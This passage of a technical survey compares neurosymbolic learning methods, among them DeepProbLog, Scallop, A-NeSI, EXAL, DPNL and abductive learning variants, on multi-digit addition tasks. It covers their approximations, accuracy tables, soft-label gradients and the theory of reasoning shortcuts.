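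They prove that approximation becomes tractable when a single *implicant*, a partial assignment that is enough to make the formula true, has almost all the probability. But in a large problem, this may require the network to already predict nearly all the variables correctly. Labels for some concepts therefore don't always remove the need for approximate inference.

These results concern the worst case over all formulas, and addition with carries is far from the worst case. To test harder formulas, Maene and colleagues took 33 problems from a model-counting competition that exact solvers solve easily. None of the polynomial-time approximations they tried consistently optimised these formulas within 10,000 steps. This is a reason for caution about the approximations in general, but the problems involved no images or neural networks, so the result doesn't show how the approximations will do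 on a particular perception task.

### Storing formulas and keeping fewer proofs

One response is to separate the reasoning from the training. Tsamoura and Michael (2020), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration*, use abduction to find every set of facts that derives a label, and join these sets with "or" into one formula. Weighted model counting then scores the formula against the network's outputs and supplies the gradient. The method works with any logic program that has procedures for deduction and abduction. In their 3 × 3 chessboard example, the label is whether the black king is safe, stalemated or mated, so three stored formulas are enough for the whole training set.

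Tsamoura and Michael report that their method is more accurate and trains more efficiently than DeepProbLog or ABL. The basic version is exact, and its formula for a label still has to cover every compatible assignment, so the formula becomes very long for large numbers. An optional version keeps only the assignments close to the network's current prediction, though Tsamoura and Michael warn that this can discard the true one. With the basic version, a developer can see the full posterior for a training example. On a new input, the rules run forward from one set of predicted symbols, so a user sees a single derivation.

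Scallop (Huang and colleagues, 2021) keeps only the k most probable proofs. This works well if a few proofs account for most of the probability, which is rarely true early in training. Suppose two images show 3 and 5, the label is their sum, 8, and a nearly untrained network slightly favours 1 + 7, 7 + 1 and 4 + 4. With k = 3, the system drops the correct pair. Training then raises the scores of 1, 4 and 7 for the first image and lowers the score of 3. Verreet, De Smet and colleagues (2024), in *EXPLAIN, AGREE, LEARN*, warn that such methods can reinforce a network's incorrect predictions.

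Scallop can show a user k proofs with their probabilities. The probability that at least one of them holds is a lower bound on the query probability, but the list doesn't show how much the omitted proofs would add.

The approximate version of DeepProbLog by Manhaeve, Marra and De Raedt (2021) also uses a subset of the proofs. It finds them by A* search, which always extends the most promising partial proof, based on its probability so far and an estimate of how much the remaining steps will lower it. The system therefore doesn't have to construct all the proofs before choosing the best. A user can see the proofs the search found, but training has the same weakness as in Scallop if the correct proof is not among them.

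DeepStochLog, from 2022, changes the language instead. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (Dickens, Pryor and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a stochastic grammar that defines a probability distribution over possible derivations. Each step of a derivation applies one of the available grammar rules, and a neural network can supply the probabilities of these choices. Different derivations are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added without the compilation that ProbLog needs for overlapping proofs. DeepStochLog's reasoning remains exact, and it can in principle show every derivation with its share of the total probability, but the user has to express the task as a grammar.

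### A network in place of the logic, or a sample of assignments

A-NeSI, which van Krieken and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a second neural network to imitate the reasoning. To make synthetic training data, the system draws probability distributions over digits, draws digits from them, and uses the rules to compute the sums. The second network learns to predict the sum from the digit distributions. The system then freezes this network and trains the digit network through it, so no step of the gradient calculation has to count assignments.

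The basic version of A-NeSI produces no proof, because a neural network computes the probability of a sum. Another version adds a network that predicts which digits best explain the answer. A user can check that these digits add up to the predicted sum, but this addition is not how the system calculated the probability.

EXAL, a method by Verreet and colleagues, uses samples of real compatible assignments. It has three steps, and in the first, "explanation" means a compatible assignment.

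1. *Explain* draws assignments that satisfy the label. It sets one variable at a time at random, fills in whatever the rules then force, and backtracks if it reaches a contradiction.
2. *Agree* gives each sampled assignment a weight proportional to its probability under the network.
3. *Learn* trains the network on the weighted assignments as if they were ordinary labels.

In the earlier example with a label of 1, drawing both compatible pairs gives the same weights as DeepProbLog, 0.96 and 0.04. If the first step draws only the less likely pair, 1 and 0, the network trains on that pair with full weight. Verreet and colleagues therefore make the sampler less likely to repeat earlier choices, so that a sample covers more distinct assignments.

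EXAL can also bound its error. The total probability of the distinct sampled assignments that satisfy the label is a lower bound on the query probability, and one minus the total for those that violate it is an upper bound. If EXAL had sampled only the pair 1 and 0 (probability 0.02), which satisfies the label, and two zeros (probability 0.16), which violate it, the query probability would lie between 0.02 and 0.84. With 15-digit numbers, a practical sample covers a tiny fraction of the assignments, so these bounds will usually be very loose at the start of training.

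A developer can inspect the sampled assignments and their weights for any example with a known label.

### Ruling out whole groups of assignments

DPNL, by Valentin and colleagues, computes the exact probability without first writing out a formula. It fixes the value of one concept at a time and calls a function, the *oracle*, after each choice. The oracle returns 1 if every way of completing the assignment gives the required answer, 0 if none does, and "unknown" otherwise. DPNL explores further only when the result is "unknown". For example, if two two-digit numbers must sum to 63 and their last digits are set to 4 and 5, the oracle can reject all 100 combinations of first digits at once, because 4 + 5 doesn't end in a 3.

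A programmer can derive an oracle from the code that computes the answer, or write a better one by hand. A weak oracle slows the search but never makes the result wrong, as long as its definite answers are correct.

DPNL takes 0.0099 seconds per example for two-digit numbers, compared with 0.48 for DeepProbLog. Its time still rises about tenfold with each extra digit, to 0.11 seconds for three-digit numbers and 1.25 for four. The published recursion does not merge branches with the same carry, so it repeats work across many of them. In the 2026 paper, Valentin and colleagues also tested the reasoning alone, using random digit probabilities instead of images. DPNL solved cases with seven or more digits per number, where ProbLog timed out.

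An approximate version, ApproxDPNL, can stop at any time. It starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, then adds the probability of each accepted group to the lower bound and subtracts the probability of each rejected group from the upper bound. If it stops with bounds of 0.62 and 0.70, the midpoint of 0.66 is within 0.04 of the exact probability. The accepted groups would also be useful to show people, since each is a partial assignment that is sufficient for the answer, and the gap between the bounds shows how much probability is unresolved. The published algorithm returns only the numbers, but recording the groups would be a small change.

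### Accuracy on longer numbers

The table gives the percentage of correct sums of two N-digit numbers. The first four columns of figures come from the 2025 experiments by Valentin and colleagues, who ran every method for a single pass through the training data. Their A-NeSI figures are for the version that also predicts the digits. The last three columns come from Verreet and colleagues, who measured EXAL themselves and took the other accuracies from the A-NeSI paper. A dash means the comparison did not include that method or length.

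| Method | N=1, one pass | N=2, one pass | N=3, one pass | N=4, one pass | N=2, published | N=4, published | N=15, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (2018) | 95.6 | 91.0 | time-out | time-out | – | – | – |
| Scallop, top k proofs (2021) | 95.1 | 82.6 | 75.2 | time-out | – | – | – |
| DeepProbLog with A* search (2021) | 81.2 | 89.5 | 83.7 | time-out | – | – | – |
| DeepStochLog (2022) | – | – | – | – | 96.4 | 92.7 | time-out |
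| A-NeSI (2023) | 95.1 | 89.5 | 77.1 | 65.8 | 96.0 | 92.6 | 75.9 |
| EXAL (2024) | – | – | – | – | 95.8 | 91.8 | 73.3 |
| DPNL (2025) | 95.5 | 91.2 | 87.9 | 82.6 | – | – | – |
| Expected with 99% correct digits | 98.0 | 96.1 | 94.1 | 92.3 | 96.1 | 92.3 | 74.0 |

The two sets of results are not comparable. A-NeSI gets 65.8% of four-digit sums right in one and 92.6% in the other. Training time probably explains most of the difference. Verreet and colleagues measured 198 minutes of training for A-NeSI on these sums, while its reasoning in the single-pass experiment took about three minutes in total.

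The last row is 0.99²ᴺ, the chance that a network with 99% digit accuracy classifies all 2N digits correctly. By the same calculation, DPNL's results correspond to a digit accuracy between 97.6% and 97.9% at every length, so its network learned to classify digits about equally well from long and short sums.

Scallop's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 points at N = 2 and 26 at N = 3, as would be expected if some runs settled on the wrong proofs early. ApproxDPNL reached 83.5% on four-digit numbers with a limit of 0.05 seconds per example. It matched exact DPNL in less than a twentieth of the reasoning time, so finishing the exact calculation seems to add little on this task.

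A-NeSI is the most accurate method in the table on 15-digit numbers, but its lead over EXAL is within the spread of the results and corresponds to about 0.1 percentage points of digit accuracy. EXAL trained in 199 minutes and A-NeSI in 1,980 on the same hardware. DeepStochLog is the most accurate on four-digit numbers, at 92.7%, but its lead is also negligible. These methods are already about as accurate as digit recognition allows, so higher scores on the same task would mostly reflect better image classifiers.

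Exact reasoning about single digits takes so little computation that approximation is unnecessary. *NeSyCat Torch* (2026) computes the sum probabilities by convolution, the standard operation for adding two independent random numbers. Trained on 3,000 pairs, it gets 94.2% of sums right, compared with 92.2% for DeepProbLog. *DeepProofLog* uses reinforcement learning to learn a policy for choosing proof steps. In its experiments, it scales better than DeepStochLog on longer numbers, and it keeps proofs that a user can read.

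### Very long sums and harder rules

*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) reports the longest additions so far, with sums over more than a thousand digits. Its goal is different: to ensure that the network's most probable values always obey the rules. It adds a final layer that changes the network's outputs to achieve this. The layer goes through the variables in a fixed order, works out which values the earlier choices still allow, and picks the most probable of those.

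The user gets one assignment that is certain to satisfy the rules, but not its posterior probability, and it may not be the most probable assignment. Suppose the rules require a sum of 8, and the network gives the first image 0.50 for a 3 and 0.45 for a 2, and the second image 0.90 for a 6 and 0.05 for a 5. Choosing the most probable digit for the first image gives 3, which forces the second to be 5. That pair has a joint probability of 0.025, while 2 and 6 have 0.405. An assignment that satisfies the rules can also misread the images. With 99% digit accuracy, the chance of reading 1,024 digits without an error is about 1 in 30,000.

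The experiments in *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* help show when an approximation does harm. One common approximation, which takes very little compute, treats parts of the rules as independent. In the example of 63, it would allow any combination of last digits that make 3 or 13 with first digits that make 6 or 5. It would therefore also count readings that add up to 53 or 73, because the two columns don't have to agree on the carry. On arithmetic tasks, nearly half the training runs with this approximation failed. On visual Sudoku, where the rules compare digits directly and there are no carries, it reached nearly 99% concept accuracy, about as good as the more careful methods.

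The paper's own method, APRICOT, keeps these connections but compresses them. It stores the table of allowed assignments as a *tensor train*, a chain of small matrices with one link per variable, and rounds the matrices when they grow too large. Its learning results match those of exact circuits wherever those circuits are feasible.

No existing compiler produces a usable exact circuit for the rules of standard 9 × 9 Sudoku, which has about 6.67 × 10²¹ valid boards. Some heavily compressed versions of APRICOT estimated the number of valid boards well but were poor at distinguishing valid boards from invalid ones. An approximation can therefore estimate the total probability well while giving much of it to the wrong assignments, and a user who asked for the reasons behind that probability could get boards that break the rules.

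## How abductive learning has chosen among candidate labels since 2020

ABL trains its network on one revised set of symbols for each example, but the label usually allows many. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of four images that show the digits of 13 and 73, labelled only with their sum, 86. The first number could be anything from 0 to 86, so abduction returns 87 candidates. One has the right digits, and each of the others has at least one wrong digit in each number. If the system selects a wrong candidate, the network learns its errors, which then affect the network's next predictions.

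The number of candidates grows about tenfold with each digit added to the numbers being summed. In *Ambiguity-Aware Abductive Learning*, He, Sun and colleagues (2024) count about 5 candidates per sum for single-digit numbers, 50 for two-digit numbers, 500 for three-digit numbers and 5,000 for four-digit numbers. Most methods since 2020 are designed to make better use of these candidates, while curriculum abductive learning, one of the newest, is designed to reduce their number.

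### Fewest changes, confidence and similarity

The original system selected the candidate with the fewest changes to the network's output, a count called the *Hamming distance*. Suppose the network classifies two images as 3 and 6, but their sum is labeled 8. Changing the 6 to a 5 or the 3 to a 2 gives the right sum. Both candidates need one change, so they tie under this rule.

Abductive learning can use the network's probabilities to choose between tied candidates. Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.90 of being a 3 and 0.08 of being a 2, and the second image 0.70 of being a 6 and 0.02 of being a 5.

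| Candidate | Changes | Product of probabilities | Average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.46 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.056 | 0.39 |

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) released ABLkit, the toolkit that He and colleagues used for their ABL baselines. Its default rule, called "confidence", takes the candidate whose symbols' probabilities have the largest product, here 2 and 6. Another option compares the average probabilities and would take 3 and 5, because a very high probability for one symbol can make up for a very low one for the other. The product is easier to justify because, if the network's errors are independent, it is the probability that both symbols are right.

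By default, ABLkit considers only the candidates that need the fewest changes, then chooses among them by confidence, though users can permit more changes. If the two images above were both 4s, the correct candidate would need two changes, so the default setting would exclude it.

A user can compare the candidates' scores to see how close the decision was. A revised label that won by 0.056 to 0.018 deserves less trust than one that won by 0.6 to 0.001. Early in training, though, the scores come from a network that has learned almost nothing, and a large margin may be due to chance in its starting weights.

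*Fast Abductive Learning by Similarity-based Consistency Optimization* addressed this dependence on the network in 2021. Earlier methods needed a network that could already tell the inputs apart to some extent. The 2021 method, ABLSim, also uses the similarity between inputs. Before classifying an image, the network computes a list of numbers, called features, which should be closer for images of the same digit than for images of different digits. A candidate that labels an image as a 7 scores higher if the image resembles others that the system has labelled 7.

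The best choice for one example now depends on the choices for all the others, and 100 examples with 87 candidates each have 87¹⁰⁰ combinations. ABLSim uses *beam search*, which goes through the examples in turn and keeps only a fixed number of the best partial combinations. If it keeps 10, it makes about 100 × 10 × 87 = 87,000 comparisons.

Similarity gives users evidence that the other rules don't, because the system could show them the images grouped under a revised label, and they could see at a glance whether the images belong together. But similarity only helps to form the groups. If the system consistently swaps the labels of the 3s and the 5s, both groups look just as coherent.

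### Weighting all the candidates

He and colleagues argue that any hard choice is risky while the network is weak, and that the system should keep every candidate in play. Their method, A³BL, gives each candidate c in the set S a weight equal to its share of the total probability:

w(c) = P(c | x) / Σ P(c′ | x), over every c′ in S

The candidates' weights form the posterior over assignments of labels to images. For each image, the system then adds up the weights of the candidates that give it the same label. For example, the target for "image 1 shows a 7" is the total weight of all candidates with a 7 in first place. The network trains on these fractional targets, called *soft labels*.

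The experiments use sums of numbers with one to four digits, where each digit is an image from one of several collections. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals, and each kind stands for a digit. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of test accuracy over five runs. These accuracies are probably for single images, since accuracy on whole sums would fall as the numbers get longer.

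| Images and rule | 1 digit | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, fewest changes | 26.6 ± 11.7 | 19.8 ± 0.1 | 12.3 ± 10.0 | 15.9 ± 5.6 |
| SVHN, confidence | 91.0 ± 1.0 | 64.7 ± 43.5 | 65.1 ± 43.8 | 65.0 ± 44.0 |
| SVHN, A³BL | 91.9 ± 0.9 | 91.8 ± 0.9 | 92.5 ± 0.4 | 92.0 ± 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, fewest changes | 31.8 ± 15.7 | 20.7 ± 3.9 | 17.3 ± 2.2 | 13.0 ± 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, confidence | 68.4 ± 1.8 | 62.9 ± 25.7 | 58.3 ± 30.2 | 62.5 ± 26.2 |
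| CIFAR-10, A³BL | 72.8 ± 1.0 | 76.1 ± 0.2 | 74.5 ± 0.4 | 72.6 ± 1.2 |

The main benefit of the weights is that they stop training from failing at random. The confidence rule often works about as well as A³BL, but its accuracy sometimes collapses. On single-digit MNIST sums it averages 79.3% with a standard deviation of 41.4, as would result from four runs at about 98% and one at about 5%. In the worst run that He and colleagues analyse, the confidence rule's accuracy on the rules improved while its accuracy on the images fell. The network classified 74% of the images of 0 as 2.

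They also tested handwritten formulas of five or seven symbols, labelled with their value. A³BL and the confidence rule scored almost the same, at 99.4% and 99.5%. He and colleagues attribute this to the small number of candidates, about 39 per formula on average. That can't be the whole explanation, because single-digit sums have only about five candidates, and the confidence rule still had a failed run on them. The variety of the formulas may matter too, since an exchange of two digits that keeps sums correct is less likely to keep products and quotients correct as well.

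Weighting takes little extra time. A³BL took 69 minutes to make five passes through the four-digit CIFAR-10 data, compared with 64 for ordinary ABL. To save time, it uses only the 32 most probable candidates. Training became unstable again with limits of 2 or 4, and raising the limit beyond a moderate number such as 8 helped little.

A user of A³BL can see which candidates it kept and the weight of each, which is more informative than a single revised label. The soft labels are less informative than the weighted candidates because they give a separate distribution for each image and do not show which digits go together.

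ABLkit's *Advanced Topics* documents A³BL and *verification learning* as ready-made options. Verification learning goes through the possible assignments from most to least probable, collects the first few that satisfy the rules, and trains the network once on each, so the second-best candidate gets the same weight as the best. If two digit images have a sum of 1 and the system collects both compatible pairs, the combined target for the first image is one half for 0 and one half for 1, regardless of the probabilities the network gave them.

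### Soft labels and DeepProbLog's likelihood

DeepProbLog's training uses the same weights. In the example of two images with a sum of 1, the candidates were (0, 1), with probability 0.48, and (1, 0), with probability 0.02.

Ordinary ABL trains on the first candidate alone. A³BL's formula gives the candidates weights of 0.96 and 0.04, so image `a` has a target of 0.96 for "0" and 0.04 for "1". Both methods use cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, so the training signal for each score that enters the softmax is the target minus the current probability.

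| Digit for image a | Current probability | Hard target | Signal | Soft target | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1 | +0.20 | 0.96 | +0.16 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| 2 to 9 together | 0.1 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |

DeepProbLog has no targets. It raises log P, where P = a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ is the query probability. If sₖ is the score for digit k of image `a`, a small change in sₖ changes every output aⱼ of the softmax: aₖ changes at the rate aₖ(1 − aₖ), and every other aⱼ at the rate −aⱼaₖ. Putting these into the chain rule gives

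∂ log P / ∂sₖ = aₖ(∂P/∂aₖ) / P − aₖ × [Σⱼ aⱼ(∂P/∂aⱼ)] / P

Every candidate contains exactly one digit for image `a`, so the sum in the square brackets is P itself and the second term is simply aₖ. The first term is the share of P that comes from candidates with digit k in first place, which is the soft target. Hence

∂ log P / ∂sₖ = soft target − current probability

For the digits 0 and 1 this gives 0.16 and −0.06, exactly the soft-label signals in the table.

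Gao and Jiang derive the same result for yes-or-no concepts. Soft-label ABL follows the same gradient as DeepProbLog if it uses all the candidates, weights them by their actual probabilities, recomputes the weights before each step, and treats the targets as fixed numbers during the step. If the loss is an average over the images, the two gradients differ only by a constant factor.

He and colleagues derive the likelihood differently, by showing that A³BL is a case of *expectation-maximisation*, a procedure that alternates between estimating hidden values from the current model and refitting the model to those estimates. Cross-entropy with the soft targets and −log P have the same gradient but different values. In the example, the cross-entropy is 0.861 over both images, and −log P is 0.693. The difference, 0.168, is the entropy of the weights 0.96 and 0.04, which stays constant during the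 step because the weights are fixed.

Hard-label ABL has a different objective. With the confidence rule, its loss is −log 0.48, so training raises the probability of the single best candidate and ignores the rest. The difference from soft labels is largest when candidates are nearly tied. In the earlier example, the two hard-to-read images each have a probability of 0.55 of being a 3 and 0.45 of being a 5. If their label is 8, the pairs (3, 5) and (5, 3) are equally probable. Choosing the first pair as a hard label pushes the prediction for image `a` towards 3 with a signal of +0.45. The soft target is one half for each digit, which gives a signal of −0.05 for 3 and +0.05 for 5. With soft labels, ambiguous examples therefore have little effect on training, and clearer examples have more influence on what the network learns.

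Because soft labels and DeepProbLog share an objective, neither gives a basis for choosing between two assignments that explain the whole training set equally well. Which one repeated training settles on depends on other things, such as the optimiser.

A³BL as published only approximates this objective, because it limits the number of candidates to 32 and uses a *temperature* of 0.3 when it turns their confidence into weights. In Gao and Jiang's version, a temperature τ raises each candidate's probability to the power 1/τ before rescaling. At τ = 0.5, the weights 0.96 and 0.04 become 0.998 and 0.002, and as τ approaches zero, the most probable candidate gets all the weight. Temperature therefore gives a continuous range between DeepProbLog's objective and ordinary ABL's.

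Even so, results can differ a great deal. On single-digit CIFAR-10 sums, He and colleagues report 72.8% for A³BL and 7.6% for DeepProbLog, which is worse than guessing one of ten classes. A single-digit sum has at most ten candidates, so the limit of 32 does not explain the gap. The temperature, the software or the training settings might, since DeepProbLog processed examples in batches of 128 and A³BL in batches of 256. The gap is therefore weak evidence about the likelihood as a training objective. On the easier MNIST images the gap is small, at 97.4% and 98.9%.

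Unlike DeepProbLog, soft-label ABL can still use any program that performs abduction.

### Learning where the errors are

Long rows of symbols can have too many candidates to list, so the system first has to decide which symbols to revise. *A Smooth Transition Between Induction and Deduction* criticises earlier ABL systems for redundant calls to the knowledge base. They can make hundreds of these calls in every round of network training, partly because they began each search at random and learned nothing from previous ones. The paper's own method, probabilistic symbol perception, trains a second network to predict the probability that each symbol is wrong. This network takes as input the probabilities for the whole row, so it can use a symbol's neighbours as well as the symbol itself.

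Suppose these probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 for a row of three symbols. The most probable guess is that only the third is wrong, at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432. The next two are that none is wrong, at 0.288, and that the second and third are wrong, at 0.108. The system tries guesses in this order and stops after a fixed number of them, T. A row of 26 symbols has about 67 million possible guesses, but the algorithm finds the T most probable without listing them all, in time proportional to l log l + T log T + lT for a row of length l.

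The guess that makes the most examples consistent then becomes a training target for the second network. A developer can also replace symbols in correct rows and train this network in advance to find the replacements.

*Abductive reflection*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, builds error detection into the perception network. The network outputs its symbols and a vector that flags those that may be wrong, and abduction recalculates only the flagged ones. In a Sudoku, for example, the network fills in the whole grid, and a solver replaces the few flagged digits. Unlike ABL's usual revisions, this also works on new inputs, if the rules restrict the symbols enough without a label.

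With either method, a user can see how much doubt the system assigned to a symbol before revising it. Unrevised symbols need the same scrutiny, because if the detector misses an error, the reasoner treats the wrong symbol as a fact and may change a correct one to fit it.

### Introducing the rules in stages

Hu and colleagues think that better selection is of limited help when there are very many candidates. Their method, C-ABL, adapts *curriculum learning*, in which a model trains on easy material before hard material. It applies this idea to the rules, starting with a small part of the knowledge base and adding the rest in phases.

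A program divides the rules before training begins.

1. It draws a graph with a node for every rule and an arrow from one rule to another if the second uses a conclusion of the first.
2. For each concept, it collects the rules that mention the concept and follows the arrows to add whatever else is necessary to reach the label.
3. It merges identical collections and sorts the rest so that the rules others depend on come first.
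4. Each phase consists of the next collection and all the earlier ones. The user can set a minimum number of concepts per phase, in which case small collections join the next one.

Reasoning about each phase's concepts must not require rules from later phases, and Hu and colleagues prove that conclusions from one phase stay valid in the next.

Digit addition shows why this might help. With all ten digits, a sum of 2 has three candidates: 0 and 2, 1 and 1, and 2 and 0. In a first phase with only the digits 0 and 1, the only candidate is 1 and 1. The network can learn what a 1 looks like from that example, so later phases start with a network that can already recognize some digits.

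The method comes with a theorem that limits the number of candidates in each phase to nᵐ, where n is the number of new concepts and m the number of images, provided the network predicts the earlier concepts better than chance. This limit can't apply to all compatible assignments. If a phase adds the digits 4 and 5 to the digits 0 to 3, the limit for two images is 2² = 4, but six ordered pairs of digits sum to 5. The theorem makes more sense as a claim about which candidates remain plausible once the network knows the old digits, and accuracy slightly above chance is a weak basis for that claim. A second theorem limits the number of training steps to growing at most with the square of the number of candidates, but it assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

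The experiments use a smaller image network than He and colleagues did and train it for 5,000 steps. They include ordinary sums of CIFAR-10 images and hexadecimal sums, in which 16 classes from the related CIFAR-100 collection serve as digits. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Rule | Decimal, 1 digit | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | Hexadecimal, 1 digit | 2 digits | 3 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
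| ABL | 70.1 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 60.9 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| A³BL | 72.1 | 75.6 | 74.7 | 73.3 | 22.5 | 60.8 | 65.8 |
| C-ABL | 71.8 | 76.7 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 63.0 | 64.3 | 66.7 |

C-ABL is the most accurate method in every test except single-digit decimal sums, where A³BL leads by less than the spread between runs. C-ABL is at most about three points more accurate than ordinary ABL, but it trains much faster. Training on four-digit sums took 133 minutes with C-ABL, 254 with ABL and 291 with A³BL.

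A³BL's advantage is also smaller in these figures than in the comparison by He and colleagues. There it beat the confidence rule by 10 points or more on CIFAR-10 sums of two to four digits, because the confidence rule had bad runs. Here ordinary ABL has no such runs, with standard deviations below two points on all the decimal sums, and A³BL leads by only about one point or less. On single-digit hexadecimal sums, A³BL breaks down and ordinary ABL does not. The risk of choosing a single candidate seems to depend on the network and the training settings as much as on the selection rule.

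C-ABL's clearest success is on a version of the earlier chess task with six kinds of pieces instead of three, where the yes-or-no label leaves a huge number of candidates. It reached 86.8%, compared with 75.0% for A³BL and 73.8% for ABL. It also converged in 2,553 training steps, compared with 3,389 for A³BL and 4,560 for ABL.

Hu and colleagues also tested C-ABL on 687 Chinese criminal judgments. A language model identifies factors such as voluntary surrender or a previous offence, and legal rules then determine the sentence length. The model first trained on 10% or 50% of the data. With 50%, C-ABL raised the F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false detections, from 0.910 to 0.920 and reduced the average error in sentence length from 0.773 to 0.722. With 10%, both methods had an average error of 0.762. C-ABL processed about a quarter to a third less text before it converged.

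Some of C-ABL's advantage in this comparison may come from how its training examples are sorted. In each phase, C-ABL trains on examples whose true concepts all belong to that phase, and it moves on when its accuracy on every one of those concepts exceeds chance. Both steps require knowing the true concepts, which the labels don't provide. For example, a sum of 2 could come from two 1s, which belong in the first phase, or from a 0 and a 2, which don't. Sorting the examples correctly therefore gives the network information about the true concepts. Users without any concept labels would need another way to order their data.

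With a curriculum, a developer can also check which rules and concepts were available when the system revised a label. If the revised labels for an old concept start to change after a new phase begins, the developer can look first at the rules or concepts added in that phase. In the training curves that Hu and colleagues show for three hexadecimal digits, the earlier concepts stayed stable when new ones were added.

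## Reasoning shortcuts (2023), or right answers from wrong concepts

Every method of choosing among candidate labels relies on other training examples to show which candidate is right. Sometimes even the whole training set doesn't show this. A system can then predict every final label correctly, obey every rule and still misread the images.

Suppose the training images show only the digits 0 to 4, and the only sums are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A single network reads each image separately as one of these five digits. The first two sums force it to read every 0 as 0 and every 1 as 1. The other two only require that if it reads a 2 as a, it reads a 3 as 5 − a and a 4 as 6 − a. All three outputs are between 0 and 4 only if a is 2, 3 or 4.

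| A 2 is read as | A 3 is read as | A 4 is read as | Proof for a 2 and a 3 | Proof for a 2 and a 4 | Answer for a 3 and a 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 3 |

Each row gives every training sum a probability of 1, so the loss is zero in all three. In the second row, the system's proof for images of a 2 and a 3 is "3 + 2 = 5". The proof is valid, but it mislabels both images, and the sum is correct only because the two errors cancel out. The errors don't cancel for a 3 and a 4, a pair missing from the training data, so the system answers 5 instead of 7.

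More images of the same four sums would not rule out either wrong row. Adding one new kind of sum that includes a 2, a 3 or a 4, such as 2 + 2 = 4, would rule out both. A network with the usual ten outputs would have six readings that fit the data instead of three.

### The definition and a theorem for DeepProbLog

DeepProbLog's coin task and the network that read every digit as 0 were early cases of reasoning shortcuts. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues introduced the name in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), which studied systems that learn a sequence of tasks with shared concepts. They proved that DeepProbLog reaches the highest possible likelihood on a training set if and only if, for every example, the network gives probability only to concept assignments compatible with the label.

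This is because the query probability equals 1 exactly when the incompatible assignments get zero probability, however the network divides the probability among the compatible ones. The true assignment is always compatible, but the likelihood does not favor it over the others.

The formal definition comes from Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. Write p(C | x) for the probabilities that the network gives to the concepts C of an input x, and p\*(G | x) for the probabilities of the true concepts G. Let L(p) be the average log probability of the training labels under the fixed rules. Then p is a *reasoning shortcut* if

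- L(p) is as high as any setting of the network can make it, and
- p(C | x) differs from p\*(G | x) for some input x.

The first condition excludes networks that only need more training or more examples of the same kind. A digit network that gets 70% of the sums right may be one of them.

The survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) defines a shortcut slightly differently, as a mapping from true concepts to predicted ones that counts as a shortcut even if it goes wrong only on combinations that never occurred in training. For example, a network that reads two images together might read every training pair correctly and still misread a new pair.

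### Counting the readings that fit

Marconato and colleagues turn the definition into something that can be counted. A *reading* α takes each true concept assignment g to a predicted assignment α(g), and a function β, given by the rules, takes each assignment to its label. The number of readings with maximal likelihood is

Σ 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data}, summed over all readings α that the network can represent.

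The bracket 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Of the readings that pass, one is the intended reading and the others are shortcuts. The formula assumes that an image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the label. Both assumptions hold for digit addition. The example with five digits has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible readings. Three pass, so two are shortcuts.

Other rules allow many more. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which the label is only whether the sum of two digits is odd or even. A network can replace each digit with its remainder after division by 2 and still always get the label right. For example, it would read images of a 7 and a 4 as 1 and 0, whose sum is odd, just as 11 is.

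If training covers every pair of digits and one network reads each image separately, a reading fits if it keeps every digit's parity or changes every digit's parity. Each digit has five possible outputs in either case, so 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 readings fit, and only one of them is right.

The count depends on four things, which Marconato and colleagues treat as the causes of shortcuts:

- **The rules.** The parity of a sum is compatible with many more pairs of digits than the sum itself.
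- **The training data.** In the 0-to-4 example, the definition of addition would be enough if the data included 2 + 2.
- **The loss.** The likelihood depends only on the label. An extra term can exclude some readings, as DeepProbLog's entropy penalty excluded the one in which every digit is 0.
- **The architecture.** A network that reads all the images together can represent far more readings than one that reads them separately.

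The last of these affects the count enormously. If the network can represent any reading, and every combination of concepts occurs in training, a label with M compatible assignments multiplies the count by Mᴹ, because the network can read each of the M true assignments as any of the M. For the parity of three bits, each of the two labels has four compatible assignments, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 readings. For the sum of two digits, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁸.

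When the same digit network is applied to each image, the number for addition falls to one, because two equal digits c sum to 2c and only c gives 2c when added to itself. DeepProbLog's original addition task has this structure, which helps explain why its digit network transferred so well from single digits to longer numbers.

Marconato and colleagues tested this prediction with data that included every combination of concepts. For each system, they trained models until 30 had reached a likelihood of at least 0.95. When DeepProbLog models processed the whole input at once, 100% learned a shortcut for three-bit parity and 96.7% did for digit addition. Two other systems gave similar results. When the models processed each bit or digit separately, none learned a shortcut.

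### When the labels are enough to find the concepts

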